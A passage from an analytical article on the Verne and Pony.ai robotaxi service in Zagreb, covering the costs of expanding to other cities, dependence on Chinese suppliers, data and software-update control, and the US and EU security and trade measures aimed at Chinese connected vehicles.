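Cindrić told AFP in May, in a report carried by The Star, that London or another major European city would already have such a service if it were easy to launch one. The sensors, computers and backup brakes can stay the same everywhere, but most of the other work has to be redone in each new place.

Checking a new map takes much longer than driving the streets to record it. Suppose a city has 1,000 kilometres of streets and the cars must drive each one five times in each direction. Ten cars averaging 20 kilometres an hour for eight hours a day could do this in about a week. Staff must then check every sign, stop line and tram track on the map, and repeat the check wherever the streets change.

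Validation, which tests whether the system can handle local traffic, takes even longer. In Zagreb, tests began about half a year before Verne sold its first ride and ten or eleven months before a car carried passengers without an operator. Paid driverless rides will come in 2027 at the earliest. A second city should go faster because the software has already learned European signs and trams. That advantage would be smaller in British cities, where traffic keeps to the left. The software would have to handle nearly every junction in mirror image, and passengers would have to get out on the other side.

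Apart from the EU approval, which is limited to 1,500 cars per model each year, every permit, including Croatia's, is valid only in the country that issued it, as Popa pointed out. In Germany, a federal office approves the vehicle and state authorities approve the area where it drives. The UK is outside the EU system and passed its own law on automated vehicles in 2024.

The local partner also needs a depot with enough electricity. If five cities share 2,000 robotaxis equally, each would have 400. A car that drives 240 kilometres a day uses roughly 48 kilowatt-hours, so the depot would have to supply nearly 2 megawatts for ten hours every night. Getting a grid connection of that size can take a year or more in a crowded city.

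With Zagreb's working hours, 400 supervised cars would need almost 1,100 operators. A company would lose a lot of money if it bought that many cars before it could remove the operators, so other cities will probably start as Zagreb did, with a handful of cars. Finding customers is the easiest step, because Uber already has them in most large European cities and its app can already offer Pony.ai's cars.

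### How fast the service has grown in Zagreb

| Date | Cars | Operating area | Driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 9 | 90 square kilometres | None |
| May 2026 | 10 | About the same | None |
| September 2026 | Probably about 10 | More than 100 square kilometres | Tests on a 22-kilometre route |
| 2027 (plan) | 30 | Whole city | Paid rides |
| No date (plan) | More than 2,000 | Zagreb and four other cities | Not specified |

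Verne's operating area grew by about 2 square kilometres a month between April and September. That pace is a poor basis for a forecast, because a company with ten cars gains little by spreading them more thinly. If it did continue, Verne would need more than 30 years to cover a city the size of Berlin.

With 30 cars in Zagreb, the service would need almost 500 in each of the other four cities to reach a total of 2,000. A fleet of 30 that doubled every year would take four years to reach 480, and the service has not yet started in any of those four cities.

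Pony.ai has grown much faster in China, where its fleet nearly tripled between November 2025 and September 2026, so production is unlikely to delay the European plan. Pony.ai and its partners have little reason to send hundreds of cars to Europe before a city there lets them sell driverless rides. In September, Verne and Pony.ai aimed to extend the driverless tests to the whole operating area over the following months, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026). Whether they manage this will be a better sign of the pace of expansion than another announcement of cities.

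### What would happen if supplies or updates stopped

Verne's service depends on BAIC, which the city of Beijing controls, for its cars and on Pony.ai for the software that drives them. BAIC would be the easier of the two to replace, because Pony.ai also installs its system in Toyota and GAC cars.

If BAIC stopped deliveries, the cars in Zagreb could keep running for a while. But BAIC doesn't sell the model in Europe, so Verne can't get spare parts from a local dealer. The fleet is also so small that one bad crash can take a tenth of the cars off the road.

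The cars would also keep driving at first if Pony.ai stopped sending updates, since the driving software runs on board and doesn't need an internet connection. Uncorrected faults and security holes would build up over the following months, and the map would become less accurate with each new set of roadworks unless Verne could update it alone. The authorities would then have good reason to stop the driverless rides. Verne could put the operators back in the cars for a time, but eventually it would have to take the cars off the road.

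Verne probably took about a year to go from choosing Pony.ai as Mobileye's replacement to the first driverless test rides. Switching suppliers again would take about as long, provided the new supplier also had a finished car to offer.

Governments could interrupt supplies even if both companies wanted to continue. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese plant after the Dutch government took control of the company. Within weeks, European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The car's computer needs American chips from NVIDIA, so the US government could also cause a shortage.

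### What the cars record and who controls the software

The cars' cameras, lidars and microphones capture what happens in the streets around them. The booking apps collect the customer's account details, pickup point and destination. Verne must be able to access at least some of the recordings, because Croatian law requires it to keep data and video for a time and the police may ask for them. Uber needs the trip and payment details for rides booked in its app. Pony.ai needs recordings of difficult scenes to correct its software.

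The partnership announcement published by CarSifu sets out who is responsible for the driving system, the fleet and the bookings, but doesn't cover how recordings are stored or how updates are approved. Companies normally settle such points in contracts and privacy notices. It matters to a regulator whether the recordings are on servers in the EU, whether staff in China can open them, and whether Verne can refuse an update.

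BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, has said that nobody in China can remotely access data from its cars or its cloud, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). Pony.ai would find such a promise harder to keep, because if its engineers in China train the software on scenes from Zagreb, they need either a copy of those scenes or remote access to them. EU privacy law can treat both as a transfer of personal data. In 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China could access European users' data. Pony.ai could blur faces and number plates before sharing the scenes, or train the software in Europe, but either would take time and money.

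Outsiders monitoring a car's data link could fairly easily detect if it sent out all its recordings. If each of the 14 cameras produces 5 megabits of compressed video a second, one car generates about 440 gigabytes in a 14-hour day. A ten-second clip of a barracks gate would be far harder to find among the clips that engineers legitimately request.

Updates are a more serious risk because they can change how the car drives. The owner can reduce this risk by having the car refuse any update without two digital signatures, one from Pony.ai and one from a European body that has tested the new version. This would stop a hasty or openly hostile update, but a well-hidden change could still pass the test. A neural network contains millions or even billions of numbers, and an inspector can't tell from them what the car would do on seeing a particular pattern at the roadside.

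### The security argument

People who want to restrict Chinese cars worry about spying and sabotage. François Kalfon, a French member of the European Parliament, and 13 colleagues sent the European Commission questions about BYD in November, AsiaOne reported. Kalfon pointed out that China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to cooperate with the state. The law also applies to Pony.ai and BAIC.

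There is little public evidence of actual spying. Kalfon wrote that Norwegian soldiers had found that rented Chinese vehicles had filmed them and their access codes for military bases, but did not name a brand. In October the US military banned BYD cars from an air base in Japan without detailing its concerns. According to Anadolu Agency's *Avrupa Parlamentosu üyelerinden BYD marka otomobillere güvenlik gerekçesiyle kısıtlama çağrısı*, Kalfon argued that Europe shouldn't wait for a proven case, and said that Britain and Poland already limit Chinese vehicles' access to military sites. Acting without proof is reasonable for a barracks, where keeping a car out causes almost no disruption, but banning a whole taxi service is much more disruptive and needs better evidence.

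The evidence that remote sabotage is technically possible is firmer. In 2025 Ruter, the Oslo region's transport authority, tested a Chinese Yutong bus and found that the maker could reach its battery and power controls over the mobile network, and in theory disable it. Nobody has shown that Yutong misused this access. An attacker could do more with a robotaxi, because its software also steers. Ten cars stopping at once would disrupt Zagreb's traffic for a morning, but five hundred stopped on command could delay ambulances across a city. Robotaxis have already blocked roads by accident, when Waymo's cars obstructed junctions in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

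### The American ban and the European proposals

The US government banned both kinds of technology in January 2025, citing the risk that a foreign power could extract data and manipulate vehicles remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025). From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell passenger cars with Chinese software for automated driving or external communication. The ban extends to Chinese communication hardware from model year 2030.

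Chinese-controlled manufacturers are also barred from offering commercial services with self-driving cars in the United States, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects this ban to cover robotaxis, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. A service like Zagreb's, with newly imported Arcfox cars and Pony.ai's software, would therefore be illegal there without a special authorisation. This makes Europe and the Middle East more important to Pony.ai.

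Congress may go further. In early December, four lawmakers from both parties announced a deal on a bill to ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). The ban would begin in 2027 and last until at least 2042, and the government could extend it five years at a time (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The House was due to vote in the second week of December, with a two-thirds majority needed to pass the bill. Neither chamber had passed it by 4 December (Prokerala, 2026, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*). Senator Ted Cruz had warned in July that the bill needed substantial changes (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

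The sponsors come from Michigan and Ohio, two centres of the American car industry. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), one of them calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices", but most of the statements are about jobs and subsidies. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't make the security risk any greater.

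The EU has so far mostly treated Chinese cars as a trade problem. It has charged extra duties on electric cars from China since late 2024, though imports were still accelerating in April 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Don’t Stop Me Now* (2026). In November it introduced import quotas on hybrids to protect its own industry, as CP24's *EU officially limits imports of Chinese hybrid vehicles* (2026) reported.

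Kalfon's group wants the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess BYD, which could then become a "high-risk supplier" under a law still being negotiated, according to EconoTimes' *French Lawmakers Urge EU to Restrict BYD Imports Over Security Concerns* (2026). Euronews' *'Kill switch', diversification, connected cars* (2026) reported on 8 December that the Commission planned to present security rules for connected cars the next day, as part of a trade package. The "kill switch" in that headline is a defence against economic coercion, not a way to stop cars remotely.

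| EU measure | Position on 8 December 2026 | Likely effect on a service like Verne's |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on electric cars from China | In force | Higher price for each imported Arcfox |
| Quotas on hybrids | In force | None, as the Arcfox is fully electric |
| Industrial Accelerator Act | Proposed | Less public support for cars without enough European content |
| High-risk suppliers under the cybersecurity law | In negotiation | Restrictions if the EU lists Pony.ai or BAIC |
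| Security rules for connected cars | Due on 9 December | Potentially the largest, if they cover driving software |

### The case for letting the cars in

European cities have few European systems to choose from. EasyMile, the French pioneer of driverless shuttles, turned to airports and industrial sites this year because it considers self-driving vehicles commercially viable there today, according to Tech.eu. Volkswagen's MOIA vans use a driving system from Mobileye, an Israeli company. Wayve in London is the most serious European developer of robotaxi software, but it was still planning driverless trials when Pony.ai was already selling driverless rides in four Chinese cities. If the EU excluded Pony.ai, many cities would probably depend on Waymo, an American company, instead.

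Supporters of restrictions can reply that Europe's suppliers will never catch up if Chinese companies take the first contracts and collect the data. Their argument is strongest if a protected European company would have a competitive system within a few years. If not, passengers would wait longer and still end up with foreign software.

Local control can reduce the security risk. Croatia already requires the remote operators to work in the country, and Verne, rather than Pony.ai, owns the cars. Verne can keep its cars away from barracks, which nobody could do with cars driven by thousands of private owners. China has used similar methods on Tesla. The company has to store data from its Chinese cars in China, and some military sites there have banned its cars.

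A ban on robotaxis alone would also do little against spying. Chinese brands had 14.6 percent of the European car market in September, according to Stumpf. If Europeans registered about 1.2 million new cars that month, roughly 175,000 of them were Chinese, compared with about ten robotaxis in Zagreb. Many of those private cars also have cameras and a data link. Sabotage is a better reason to treat robotaxis separately, because their software drives without a human who could override it.

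Delay could also lead to more deaths, but only if the cars are safer than human drivers. Two thousand robotaxis driving 240 kilometres a day would cover about 175 million kilometres a year. Over that distance, human drivers in Croatia would have roughly 120 injury crashes. If the robotaxis had half as many, each year of delay would mean about 60 more injury crashes. Pony.ai hasn't yet shown such a reduction in Europe, and the record in Zagreb is far too short to show one.

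Supporters of a ban would need to show that a serious risk remains despite two signatures, European servers and restricted routes, and that a ban would reduce it at an acceptable cost. The companies would need to let an outside laboratory check where the data go and who can change the software. They should also cut all connections between the Zagreb cars and China for a month, with operators on board, while the laboratory records what stops working. Ten cars are enough for this test, and the results would be more useful if a city had them before buying five hundred cars.
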